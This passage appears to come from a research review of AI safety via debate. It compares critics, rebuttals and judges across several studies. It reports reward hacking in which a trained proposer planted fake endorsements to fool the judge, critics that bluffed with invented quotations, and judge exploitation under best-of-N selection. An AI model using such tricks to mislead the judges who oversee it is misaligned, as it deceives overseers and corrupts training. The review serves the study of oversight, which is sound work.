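The score hardly depends on the judge or the prompt when there is a critic, but it improves a lot with a better judge when there isn't. A better judge therefore cuts debate's lead over consultancy from 14 points to about 2, which is no longer statistically significant. With the original judge, changing the prompt halves the lead. Elasky and colleagues therefore treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for this pairing, and give a range of 7 to 16 points across the three successful pairings. The full debate never beats the critique alone in this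 table.

To find out whether judges were checking the criticism, the researchers had Claude Opus review samples of their written verdicts. It looked for signs that the judge had done some work of its own, such as running through the program with a new input. These are the shares of correct verdicts in which it found such work:

| Judge | Answer only | Answer and its defence | Answer and critique | Full debate |
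|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three that benefited | 78–98% | 88–100% | 97–100% | 91–100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The two judges that didn't benefit checked far less once a critic was present, and seem to have relied on its opinion instead. Both checked more often after the full debate than after the critique alone, so the rebuttals may have prompted some extra checking, but their verdicts didn't improve. Each percentage is uncertain by 10 to 13 points, and no person has confirmed the reviewer's labels, but the fall from 82% to 16% is too large for these problems to explain.

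In one example, a programming problem asks for a tree, a branching diagram of $n$ points, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given number. The smallest possible total is $2n-1$, but the program being judged ruled out only totals below $n$. Without a critic, the judge went through the sample inputs from the problem, found no errors and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked through a three-point tree, saw that its total couldn't be less than 5, and rejected the program.

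In the other example, a program printed 4 for an input of 0 when the correct output was 1. The critic named this failing input in its last speech, although it misstated what the program would print. The gpt-oss judge replied with a table in which it wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for 0, and it accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Adding a critic uses more computation as well as introducing opposition, so Elasky and colleagues tried using the extra computation for a second consultant instead, on the two Qwen pairings. Each consultant wrote and defended its own answer without seeing the other's, and the judge assessed both. With the larger models, macro-F1 rose from 0.695 with one consultant to 0.717 with two. That increase could be chance, and the score is still far below the 0.833 for debate. With the smaller models, macro-F1 fell from 0.694 to 0.638, although debate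 hadn't helped that pairing either.

This doesn't contradict Arnesen and colleagues' good results with double consultancy. Their consultants had to defend opposite answers, so one always argued for the truth. Here both consultants could choose the same wrong answer, and neither had to find faults in the other's answer.

Five pairings are too few to establish the two conditions. A measure unrelated to debate would rank the three successful pairings above the other two by luck one time in ten, and the researchers considered several measures. The same two pairings also failed both conditions, so the experiment can't show which condition matters more. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions might partly reflect the models' general capability. Rerunning the judging with a stronger judge gives some independent support to the claim about the critic's advantage, but only for one pairing.

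### How much was left for a reply to do?

In Elasky and colleagues' setup, the critic loses if it objects to an answer that the judge finds correct. There is therefore much less for a reply to rebut than in a debate where the critic always attacks.

A proposer with a right answer needs to reply only when the critic wrongly objects, which happened in 0.8%, 1.7% and 3.5% of debates on the three successful pairings. Perfect replies to these objections could have raised accuracy by no more than those amounts. The critics rightly objected in 19% to 29% of debates, where the proposer's extra speeches defended a wrong answer.

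The critics' more common mistake was to approve a wrong answer, which they did in 7% to 20% of debates. Debaters couldn't change position, so both sides defended the same error in the remaining speeches. More rounds would not have helped the judge, because neither side would have pointed out the mistake.

Replies can contain useful information, because a judge who checks them can learn that a critic's objection is false. On one puzzle, the critic complained that the proposer had put a 7 in a row that didn't allow one. The proposer quoted the row, which had no 7 in it, but the critic repeated the complaint. On a programming problem, a critic traced through a correct program but left out a step that reduced a counter. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the same faulty trace.

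A critic rewarded for winning votes against the proposer would probably make more false objections, so replies might help more. Elasky and colleagues' results therefore support leaving out the reply when the critic has a reason to be accurate, but are weaker evidence for doing so when it has a reason to attack everything.

### Scoring an essay

In *MADRAG*, Keramati, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a short debate to grade student essays on separate qualities, such as ideas, organisation, and spelling and grammar. One model, the advocate, listed only strengths. Another, the sceptic, read the advocate's speech and replied with only weaknesses. Both sides can be right, because an essay usually has both strengths and weaknesses. A judge then gave a score, using previously graded essays from across the scale as examples.

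The essays have no known correct grades, so the researchers measured the system's agreement with human graders. They used quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and which penalises large disagreements much more than small ones. On one of their two sets of essays, with GPT-5 as the underlying model, the system's agreement with human graders on ideas was 0.75, compared with 0.69 between two human graders. On spelling and grammar, the corresponding figures were 0.19 and 0.57.

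When Keramati and colleagues removed parts of the system, they found that the graded examples did most to put scores at the right level, while the debate helped with broader qualities such as ideas. This makes sense because the judge can't tell from either speech where the boundary between a 3 and a 4 is, even if the advocate is right that an essay's argument is original and the sceptic is right that it lacks evidence.

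A rebuttal can settle a debate about code, because a single input that breaks a program shows that the program is wrong, but a weakness in an essay doesn't cancel its strengths. Here the advocate was told to mention only strengths and the sceptic only weaknesses, so further speeches would lengthen both lists without making it clear how to weigh them. The human grades are also an imperfect standard, since graders often disagree with each other. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether rebuttals help a judge find the truth.

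### Why the replies changed so little

The replies themselves may have contained little information. This is the most likely explanation for Arnesen and colleagues' debates, where a very small model wrote the speeches and the two sides made nearly the same accusation against each other. It fits Elasky and colleagues' debates less well, since some replies there correctly identified an error in the critique.

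Some judges also failed to use the information they had. Gemini 1.5 Pro missed flaws in the logic puzzles, often after the losing debater had explained them, and gpt-oss-20B overlooked the input that broke the program. These judges needed to check better, and more speeches would have given them more to misread. But this can't explain why replies made no measurable difference for the three successful pairings in Elasky and colleagues' study, where the judges almost always did some checking of their own and gained a lot from the critique.

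The simplest explanation for those pairings is that one good critique settles the question. As in the dispute over the smaller circuit, the critic only has to find one input that makes the program fail, and the judge only has to run the program on it. If the program fails, no reply from the proposer can change that, and if it doesn't, the judge can see that the objection was false. Puzzles are similar, because one example grid that breaks the proposed rule is enough to reject it. Story questions can be even simpler when one quotation reveals the answer.

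None of these tasks is much like the chess problem, where each reply depends on the move before it. Rounds should matter most for questions like that, such as whether a plan is safe when every objection has a possible fix and every fix may create a new problem. The experiments give good evidence that rebuttals add little when a judge can check a single decisive point, but they hardly test these longer disputes.

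The debaters' lack of training may also matter. In the conference version of their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues call the result on rounds a mildly negative sign for debate, but add that models might learn in training to make better use of later speeches. Arnesen and colleagues trained their models for two-round debates and still found no benefit over one round, though they used only two cycles of training and a model with 8 billion parameters.

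## Do extra rounds help when models are trained to win?

A speech that rarely changes a verdict on the model's current answers may still matter in training, because training changes the answers. Suppose that one wrong answer in 1,000 contains a trick that raises the judge's chance of accepting it from 30% to 90%. A speech exposing the trick would change fewer than one verdict in 1,000, too few for any of the labelling experiments to detect. Suppose also that each training update scales the frequency of each kind of answer in proportion to its reward. Wrong answers with the trick get three times the reward of those without it, so the odds that a wrong answer contains the trick triple with each update. After ten updates, 98% of wrong answers contain it. If an opponent exposes the trick every time, it brings no extra reward and stays rare.

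Real training is less orderly, but Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that a model's ability to persuade the judge carried over to new mathematics problems more fully than its mathematical skill did. They suggest this is because the judge's weaknesses vary less from problem to problem than the mathematics does.

With extra speeches, critics and proposers can also learn new tricks for their critiques and rebuttals, so training can make later rounds more harmful as well as more useful. Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie, as long as its attacks improve the proposer's first answer, which is the only part they keep after training.

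### An early attempt with one speech each

Anthropic trained debaters in 2023 using one-shot independent arguments. In its earlier attempts at multi-round debate, the models had ignored their opponents and couldn't stay coherent for several rounds. In the one-shot format, each debater wrote a single opening statement without seeing the other's and tried to answer the most obvious objections in advance.

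A version of Claude 2 argued both sides of 1,586 two-choice QuALITY questions before a judge that couldn't see the stories the questions were about. Each debater's reward was the judge's score for its own answer minus the score for the other answer. The researchers also trained the judge using the right answers. On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% after 50 training steps. A second judge, trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments, stayed at about 67%.

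The improvement seems to have come from the judge rather than the debaters. Accuracy for each version of the judge was measured across the same range of debaters. The debaters did learn to win more often, but in matches between equally strong debaters, greater skill had no clear effect on accuracy. The experiment had no multi-round version for comparison. Arnesen and colleagues made that comparison a year later, also with reading questions, and found no gain from a second round.

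### Training against a critic

Kenton and colleagues compared three set-ups in August 2026. In all of them, Alice solves a mathematics problem and the judge decides whether her final answer is right. In the first, the judge reads only her solution. In the second, called AB, the judge also reads a critique from Bob. The third, called ABA, adds a rebuttal from Alice.

One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both Alice and Bob. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that doesn't change during training. The problems resemble those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for school students. The judge can solve about two-thirds of them alone, slightly more than Alice can at the start, but she soon overtakes it. The researchers know the answers but use them only to measure accuracy, so the judge's mistakes affect training as they would on questions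 whose answers nobody could check.

The judge votes eight times on each debate, and Alice and Bob split the reward in proportion to the votes each receives. This makes the game constant-sum, so Bob can gain only what Alice loses.

The researchers choose a speech at random to train, generate several versions of it, play each debate to the end and reinforce the versions that receive more reward. Alice's solutions get about half of the training when the debate includes a critique, and about a third when it also includes a rebuttal. Each extra speech therefore leaves less training for the solutions, which are the only part the researchers keep.

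| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the answer only | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the answer and a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers, with no judge | 77.3% |

The critique closed 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the true answers:

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45.$$

Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that the critique produced a higher peak. They acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison uses three answer-only runs and four runs with a critique.

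After the peak, the answer-only model's accuracy fell, but the model with a critic stayed close to its best. This matters more than the two-point difference because developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked if nobody knows the true answers. They need a method that still works if they train for too long.

### How the critic changed Alice's answers

Without a critic, Alice learned to add comments to her solutions in which an imaginary Bob, or the judge, agreed with her reasoning. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

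In one problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile while the boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order during the day. Letter 8 is finished before lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. Alice answered 128, assuming that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. The right answer is 704, because letter 9 might already be finished or might arrive later in the afternoon. Alice also wrote that Bob couldn't find any flaws and that the judge could follow the argument, although Bob wasn't taking part. The judge repeated her reasoning and accepted the answer.

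Alice didn't develop this habit when she faced a real critic, probably because pretending that Bob agrees is useless when the judge can read his objection. Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand why debate kept the judge reliable. Alice still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

Bob learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped or hadn't justified, which often convinced the judge. He also quibbled about wording, such as whether a number had to be real, but this rarely won him a majority of the votes. He did both even when his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, because his reward came only from votes against Alice.

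In one debate, Alice had to find the smallest possible value of an expression. She worked out a lower bound for one quantity, then assumed the quantity could reach it. Bob pointed out in under 100 words that it couldn't, and the judge checked his claim and ruled against her. In another debate, Bob accused Alice of contradicting herself in a correct solution about logarithms. The judge worked through the solution and rejected the accusation without a reply from Alice.

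Kenton and colleagues also showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one it preferred. This is close to one-shot independent arguments, since neither solution responds to the other. The model learned to exploit the judge even faster than when it submitted a single solution. One possible reason is that the two solutions often gave the same answer, which left the judge to choose on style. This preliminary test is weak evidence about debaters who have to defend opposite answers.

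### When a rebuttal helped

Adding a rebuttal did not help in preliminary runs with the standard judge. Kenton and colleagues think this is because the critique alone kept the judge reliable.

They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its explanations to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems alone. Now the extra speech helped, and the judge's verdicts stayed most reliable with a rebuttal, less reliable with only a critique, and least reliable with only the answer. Alice's accuracy on new problems followed the same order. With a rebuttal, she was nearly as accurate under the weakened judge as she was under the standard judge with only a critique. The evidence is a set of training curves, without the statistical comparison that the researchers made for the main experiment.

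The debates themselves were less encouraging, because Bob mostly bluffed against the weakened judge. He invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed she had misread the problem, using bold type and capitals for emphasis. Alice's rebuttals also used bold type and capitals, and made accusations against Bob. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics than it did without a rebuttal, and Alice's first answers improved.

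Bob's critiques looked much the same whether or not Alice could answer them, so these runs don't support the argument that rebuttals give a critic less to gain from lying. The rebuttals seem to have helped by undoing some of the damage his critiques did.

A dishonest critic doesn't necessarily ruin training, though. In another experiment with the weakened judge, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers and Bob to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. Bob kept inventing errors throughout training. Alice stopped following her instructions, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win, and reached about the same peak accuracy as in the ordinary debates.

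Kenton and colleagues print one debate in which they say a rebuttal saved a correct answer. Alice had used calculus to reach the correct answer of 529. Bob told the judge to look closely at her derivative but named no error. Alice replied that the derivative was correct, and the judge accepted her answer. But the judge might have dismissed such a vague objection anyway. To find out, the researchers would have to show the judge the same debate without that last speech.

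A rebuttal also lets Alice speak last instead of Bob. A judge that always believed the last speaker would score badly on the Matthews correlation coefficient in both formats, so a bias toward the last speaker is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. The bias could still explain part of it if Alice misleads the judge less when she speaks last than Bob does when he speaks last.

### Keeping the critic short

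All these results depend on the word limits on critiques. In the early runs without a limit, Bob won so often that Alice's accuracy collapsed. A proposer who loses every time gets the same reward for right and wrong answers, so she has no incentive to give right ones.

Kenton and colleagues think Bob has a built-in advantage because he can tailor his attack to Alice's solution, while she has to write one that survives any attack. They see some benefit in this, since it forces her to be very convincing. But Bob also won with long, emphatic speeches that had little to do with the mathematics.

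The word limits applied to critiques and rebuttals, but not to private reasoning or Alice's solutions. Debaters lost reward for every word over the limit. Peak accuracy was similar with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, but at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

A word limit may leave a critic without room to explain a subtle mistake. This drawback is hard to see in contest problems, where one wrong line is often enough to show that a solution fails. In a long research report, a flaw might take 500 words to explain, and a 100-word version could look like another bluff. A word limit also doesn't stop short tricks such as invented quotations. Several short rounds might let a critic explain more without overwhelming the judge, but Kenton and colleagues never gave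 Bob a second speech.

Explaining a mistake can be hard for reasons other than limited space. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Bob using the true answers and kept Alice fixed. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but he improved only slowly when his reward depended on getting the judge to reach the right verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or too resistant to changing its verdict.

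### Choosing the answer that survives

Arcadia Alignment looked for similar effects without training a model. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each critique, for a total of about 52,500 speeches at a cost of roughly $500. The main judge, Qwen3.6-35B, was asked whether the answer was right, "yes" or "no", and its probability of "yes" was the score.

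The researchers then used a procedure called nested best-of-N. The critic first picks the most damaging critique of each answer, and the proposer then picks the answer with the highest score after that critique. Here is a made-up example with three answers and three critiques of each:

| Answer | Truth | Score with no critique | Scores after each critique | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
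| 1 | Wrong | 0.90 | 0.85, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| 2 | Right | 0.70 | 0.65, 0.60, 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 3 | Wrong | 0.60 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

With no critic, the proposer picks answer 1, which impresses the judge but is wrong. With a critic that picks the most damaging critique, the proposer picks answer 2, because one critique exposes the flaw in answer 1. If rebuttals are allowed, the proposer picks the best reply to each critique, and the critic picks the critique that does the most damage after that reply.

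The researchers can also vary how hard each side tries to win. Instead of always taking the top answer, they calculate what would happen if the proposer drew $n$ answers at random, with repeats allowed, and kept the best. If an answer has rank $r$ out of $N$, with rank $N$ the best, its chance of selection is

$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

With 50 answers, the chance of selecting the top one is 2% when $n = 1$ and 18% when $n = 10$. If accuracy falls as $n$ rises, the proposer is winning by exploiting the judge.

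Arcadia Alignment used 28 problems: ten programming problems from LiveCodeBench, plus grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and theorems to prove in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It chose problems that Sonnet got right in roughly 5% to 60% of attempts. The general pattern was the same on 30 more problems, chosen at random from those that Sonnet got right only some of the time.

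| | Programming | Puzzles | Lean proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer tries harder, no critic | Accuracy falls | Accuracy rises by about 20 points | Signs of judge hacking |
| Add a critique | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises |
| Add a rebuttal | Rises further | Rises further | Falls |
| Debate compared with extra thinking for the proposer | Debate is better | Debate is better | Extra thinking is better |

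The last row controls for length by giving the proposer extra thinking instead of a critic. This raised accuracy on all three tasks, but not to the level of debate on programming and puzzles. The control equalises how much the models write but not how much the judge reads. On programming, the researchers also let the judge reason before answering. This helped when there was no critic and otherwise changed little, so the judge was getting something from the debate that it couldn't get from its own reasoning.

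### Does the critic have to try hard?

A follow-up comment on Arcadia Alignment's post reports that averaging the judge's scores over many critiques helped a lot. Letting the critic pick the most damaging one added almost nothing further, except in programming debates with rebuttals. Picking the best rebuttal also made little difference. In the made-up example, the right answer already has the highest average score, so the proposer would choose it even if the critic picked a critique at random.

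Trying harder did help the critic on five of the ten programming problems, where only a few critiques contained a working counterexample. In one problem, a walker moves at random along the branches of a tree, and the program has to calculate the average number of steps the walker takes to visit every point. The program used a formula that its author had guessed from a single sample. Two critiques tested it on a tree with a centre and two neighbouring points, for which the formula gives 6. The weaker critique also calculated 6 but called the match accidental, and the judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being right. The stronger one calculated 4, and the judge put the chance at zero. The true average is 5, so the stronger critique had found a real failure but miscalculated the average.

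On another problem, even the harshest critiques contained no working counterexample. Selecting them made the proposer less accurate, since they were only more persuasive.

With so few problems, the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a small benefit from a critic that tries harder. Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs suggest a larger benefit, since using a critic that didn't learn alongside Alice gave results no better than using no critic at all. The two findings are compatible if a fixed critic is good enough at first but the proposer eventually learns what the critic misses. Best-of-N can't test this because it selects answers separately for each problem, so it can't develop a trick that works on all of them. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that a stronger critic may help only once the proposer has learned to exploit the ordinary one.

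### Why rebuttals did more here than in labelling

Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals in one-off labelling, but they point out in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that this result may not carry over to training. The later results suggest that whether rebuttals help depends largely on how often the critic attacks right answers. Elasky and colleagues' critics rarely did so in the pairings where debate worked, so a rebuttal had little to correct.

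Arcadia Alignment, by contrast, told its critics never to concede, so they attacked every right answer. Its critics also couldn't reason privately, and they often listed several imaginary flaws before finding a real one. By late in training, Kenton and colleagues' Bob rarely conceded either.

But false objections don't always make a rebuttal necessary. Kenton and colleagues' standard judge could usually reject Bob's false objections unaided, and the rebuttal added nothing with that judge. Rebuttals don't always help weak judges either. In Elasky and colleagues' study, rebuttals changed many of the weakest judge's verdicts but were wrong about as often as they were right. The best explanation so far is that rebuttals help when the critic often attacks right answers, the judge can't dismiss those attacks alone, and the reply contains something the judge can check.

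The Lean proofs probably didn't meet the last condition. If a critic says that a proof relies on a lemma that doesn't exist, the proposer can insist that it does, and a judge that can't run the proof can rely only on its memory. With these proofs, rebuttals won the proposer more votes but lowered its accuracy.

This explanation is untested. Neither group reports varying the critic's incentive to attack while keeping the judge and tasks the same, or says whether training makes rebuttals more useful. Researchers could test the effect of training by saving debates from early and late in a training run and having the judge rule on each one with and without the rebuttal. If rebuttals are needed to counter tricks that spread during training, removing them should change few early verdicts and many late ones.

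It is also unclear whether Alice's reply has to respond to Bob's critique to be useful. She could instead write a second defence of her solution, of the same length, without seeing the critique. If that worked as well, the benefit would come from the extra text or from having the last word. Arcadia Alignment's results on averaging suggest also comparing a rebuttal with several more independent critiques of the same answer, bought for the same money.

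## Do later rounds favour the more fluent debater?

When Kenton and colleagues allowed longer critiques, their critic began using bold type and emphatic language. If persuasion also builds from one speech to the next, a fluent, dishonest debater will mislead judges more in four rounds than in one.

The worry that later rounds favour the more fluent debater combines three claims, and each needs different evidence. The mildest is that fluent debaters win more often, which could be harmless because fluency also helps debaters who are right. A more serious claim is that fluent debaters win more often even when they are wrong, but this would be a problem for one-shot arguments too. The third claim, and the only one that counts against rounds in particular, is that the advantage of fluency grows as the debate goes on. For example, a fluent debater defending a wrong answer might win 60% of one-round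 debates but 70% of longer ones.

### A toy model

A made-up model shows how later rounds could favour the more fluent debater. Suppose the judge keeps a running score and rules for the truth if the total is positive. Each round adds 0.5 for the true side. It also adds 0.75 if the more fluent debater defends the truth, or subtracts 0.75 if that debater defends the false answer. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 covers everything else.

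The score therefore drifts by an average of $d$ per round, where $d$ is 1.25 if the fluent debater is right and −0.25 if the fluent debater is wrong. After $r$ rounds, the total has an average of $dr$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{r}$, so

$$\text{judge accuracy} = \Phi(d\sqrt{r}),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $x$.

| Rounds | Fluent debater is right | Fluent debater is wrong | Average of the two | Equally fluent debaters |
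|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 40% | 65% | 69% |
| 2 | 96% | 36% | 66% | 76% |
| 4 | 99% | 31% | 65% | 84% |
| 16 | 100% | 16% | 58% | 98% |

Going from one round to four leaves average accuracy at about 65%, but lowers it by nine points in debates where the more fluent side is lying. Several experiments with model judges found that rounds had no average effect, and such a result can hide this kind of harm. However, those experiments mostly used two copies of the same model, so neither side had much extra fluency to exploit.

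In the model, extra rounds amplify whichever advantage is larger, truth or fluency. If fluency is worth only 0.25 per round, accuracy in debates against a fluent liar still rises from 60% after one round to 69% after four. Extra rounds therefore lower accuracy only when fluency outweighs the truth in a typical round.

The model leaves out repetition and refutation. In the model, every round adds as much new evidence and charm as the one before. Real debaters run out of evidence and start repeating themselves, and a good rebuttal can cancel the effect of an earlier speech instead of just adding points for the other side. The next table shows what happens if either advantage counts only in the first round.

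| What counts after round one | Fluent debater is wrong: 1 round → 4 rounds | Fluent debater is right: 1 round → 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Truth and fluency | 40% → 31% | 89% → 99% |
| Truth only | 40% → 73% | 89% → 92% |
| Fluency only | 40% → 11% | 89% → 96% |

More rounds protect the judge if fluency mostly makes a good first impression, but they are dangerous if the best evidence comes out in the opening speeches and only persuasion is left. The numbers are invented, but they make the empirical question more precise, which is whether debaters run out of evidence while they can still persuade the judge.

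### When persuasive debaters helped

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) provides the best evidence that skilled debaters help judges reach the truth. Its models are long out of date, but few later studies have varied the debaters' skill so systematically. The questions were about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read, though the judge could see which of their quotations were genuine. The debates lasted three rounds, and in each round the debaters wrote simultaneously, using at most 150 words each.

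| Judge | Accuracy with no help | With consultancy | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness by how often a debater won, after making it argue both sides of each question. This doesn't require knowing the right answers. They then converted win rates into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the expected win rate of the first is

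$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}.$$

"Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers" made debaters more persuasive mainly through best-of-N sampling, in which a second model chose among up to 32 candidate speeches. Having a model criticise a draft and rewrite it worked less well. In a tournament between 20 versions of four models, debaters won more often when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. Verdicts were also more accurate when two copies of a persuasive model debated each other than when two copies of a weak one did.

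In consultancy, however, as consultants became more persuasive, they improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. So the benefit in debate came from making both sides more skilled at once.

Part of that skill lay in using evidence, which this report does not count as fluency. The stronger debaters used more and longer genuine quotations, while the weaker ones more often made quotations up. A skilled debater can draw on the whole story for evidence when defending the right answer, but only on passages that happen to sound helpful when defending the wrong one. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the arguments, accuracy dropped because the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily.

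Debaters' persuasiveness ratings partly reflected the length of their speeches. When the researchers asked for speeches of 100, 200 or 300 words, ratings rose with length, and the judge preferred longer speeches even when they were worse. The main experiment therefore had a strict word limit.

### When the debaters are unequal

The ratings give a rough idea of what happens when the better debater has the wrong answer, which accuracy in debates between two copies of one model doesn't show. GPT-4-Turbo had a rating of 141 and GPT-3.5 had −60, both with best-of-16. By the rating formula, GPT-4-Turbo should win 76% of their debates, averaged over those where it is right and those where it is wrong. Even if it won every debate where it was right, it would have to win 52% of the others to reach that average, so the judge would choose the right answer at most 48% of the time when the weaker debater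 argued for it.

This result is calculated from fitted ratings, not counted from actual debates, but it supports the claim that a more skilled debater can win while arguing for the wrong side. It also explains why debate researchers usually make the debaters equally capable. Equally capable models may still have unequal roles, as when a critic only has to find fault, or one may happen to have falsehoods that sound more plausible.

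People and models also seem to differ in what persuades them. Khan and colleagues had people judge debates from GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1, two debaters whose ratings with model judges were 139 points apart. People judged about equally well with both, and less well than with GPT-4-Turbo. A debater that has learned to persuade a model judge may therefore be less fluent, or fluent in a different way, when the judge is a person.

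### Accuracy from one round to six

Khan and colleagues also ran debates of up to six rounds on 400 questions, with two copies of GPT-4-Turbo as debaters. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weak judge, became significantly less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed high but did not improve. In consultancy, however, accuracy rose with the number of rounds, possibly because the judge kept asking questions and became less inclined to agree with the consultant.

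Khan and colleagues suggest that the debater with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive to model judges as the rounds go on, though some of their own data points the other way. At each round, the model that selected speeches estimated how likely the judge was to pick each debater's answer. These estimates rose with each round for the right answer and fell for the wrong one. They came from GPT-4-Turbo, which was also the judge whose performance held steady across rounds, so perhaps only a strong judge can follow a long exchange.

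Neither result matches the toy model's column for equally fluent debaters, where accuracy rises from 69% to 84% over four rounds. The debaters seem to have run out of evidence. In 67% of people's mistaken verdicts on debates, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often repeating one from an earlier round instead of finding a new one. Later rounds might be more useful if the honest debater searched for evidence better.

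Judges didn't feel that these debates were too long. Of 16 who answered a survey, none said they usually made up their mind after the first round, and 44% thought that more than three rounds would be useful. This is weak evidence that later rounds help, since judges may enjoy a longer debate or feel surer after it without becoming more accurate.

### Where skill stopped helping

Other studies have not consistently found a link between persuasive debaters and accurate verdicts. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study found it for questions about stories the judges could not read, but not for mathematics, science and logic questions that they could read in full. Training made Anthropic's debaters more persuasive but did not clearly make verdicts more accurate, even when the stories were hidden from the judges.

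A likely reason for the difference is that a skilled debater with no hidden text to quote can only explain the problem better, and a judge who can't follow a good explanation may be impressed by a bad one. Whether skill favours the truth then depends much more on the judge.

Better-written arguments can also be less persuasive. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. Before the debates, they asked each model repeatedly, in different words, which side it favoured. Models won more often when they argued for that side. But when another model compared pairs of arguments, it rated those that went against the writer's own view as better, especially for clarity and relevance. Because the questions had no right answers, the study can't show whether the debates favoured the truth.

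### Conversations and single messages

Research on political persuasion offers a rough comparison between one message and many. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked British adults how much they agreed with a political statement before and after an AI model tried to change their minds. Some people read a single 200-word message. Others had a conversation with the model, which lasted seven turns on average.

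With GPT-4o, conversations were 41% more persuasive than the single message, and with GPT-4.5, 52% more. The message moved opinions by about seven points on a 100-point scale, and the conversation by about ten. This is the clearest evidence that extra turns help a persuader. But the conversations also contained more text, and the model could respond to each person's doubts, which a debater can do only if the judge speaks.

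The most persuasive approach was to fill the conversation with factual claims. Telling the model to provide information made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be persuasive, and each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of opinion change. The instructions and training that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A debate judge who responds the same way would reward a list of dubious claims over one sound argument.

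A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), separates the number of turns from the amount of text. It compared AI models with several groups of people, including 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international tournament. The models were more persuasive than every group. Forty-three of the debaters then had two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but the AI was still more persuasive by 4.1 points.

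The debaters drew level only when the researchers slowed the AI down to human speed and held it to messages of human length.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Turns per conversation | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 6.5 | |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 6.4 | −4.2 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.7 | −4.1 points |

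The restricted AI had almost as many turns as the unrestricted one but made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37. Much of the AI's advantage over experts therefore came from how much it could say in each turn. Speed changed along with length, so we can't tell how much each contributed. For debate, the result suggests total word count may matter more than the number of rounds. Four 50-word speeches would then give a fluent debater no more room than one 200-word speech.

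People were poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

Nobody argued the other side in either study, so both are closer to consultancy than to debate. An opponent could have pointed out the false claims, or at least made as many claims of their own. In Rahman and colleagues' debates about COVID-19, people's judgements became more accurate, while consultancy tended to raise their confidence whether they were right or wrong. The persuasion studies do show the difficulty a judge faces when the opponent is weak, absent or has no speeches left.

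### Rhetoric with an opponent present

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* tested rhetorical tricks in two-sided debates. Models argued that either the real culprit or an innocent suspect was guilty in four detective stories. Each side wrote an account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal. The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to include padding, professional-sounding jargon, a logical fallacy, or constant references to the facts that side had presented first. Each of the 369 judges read one debate.

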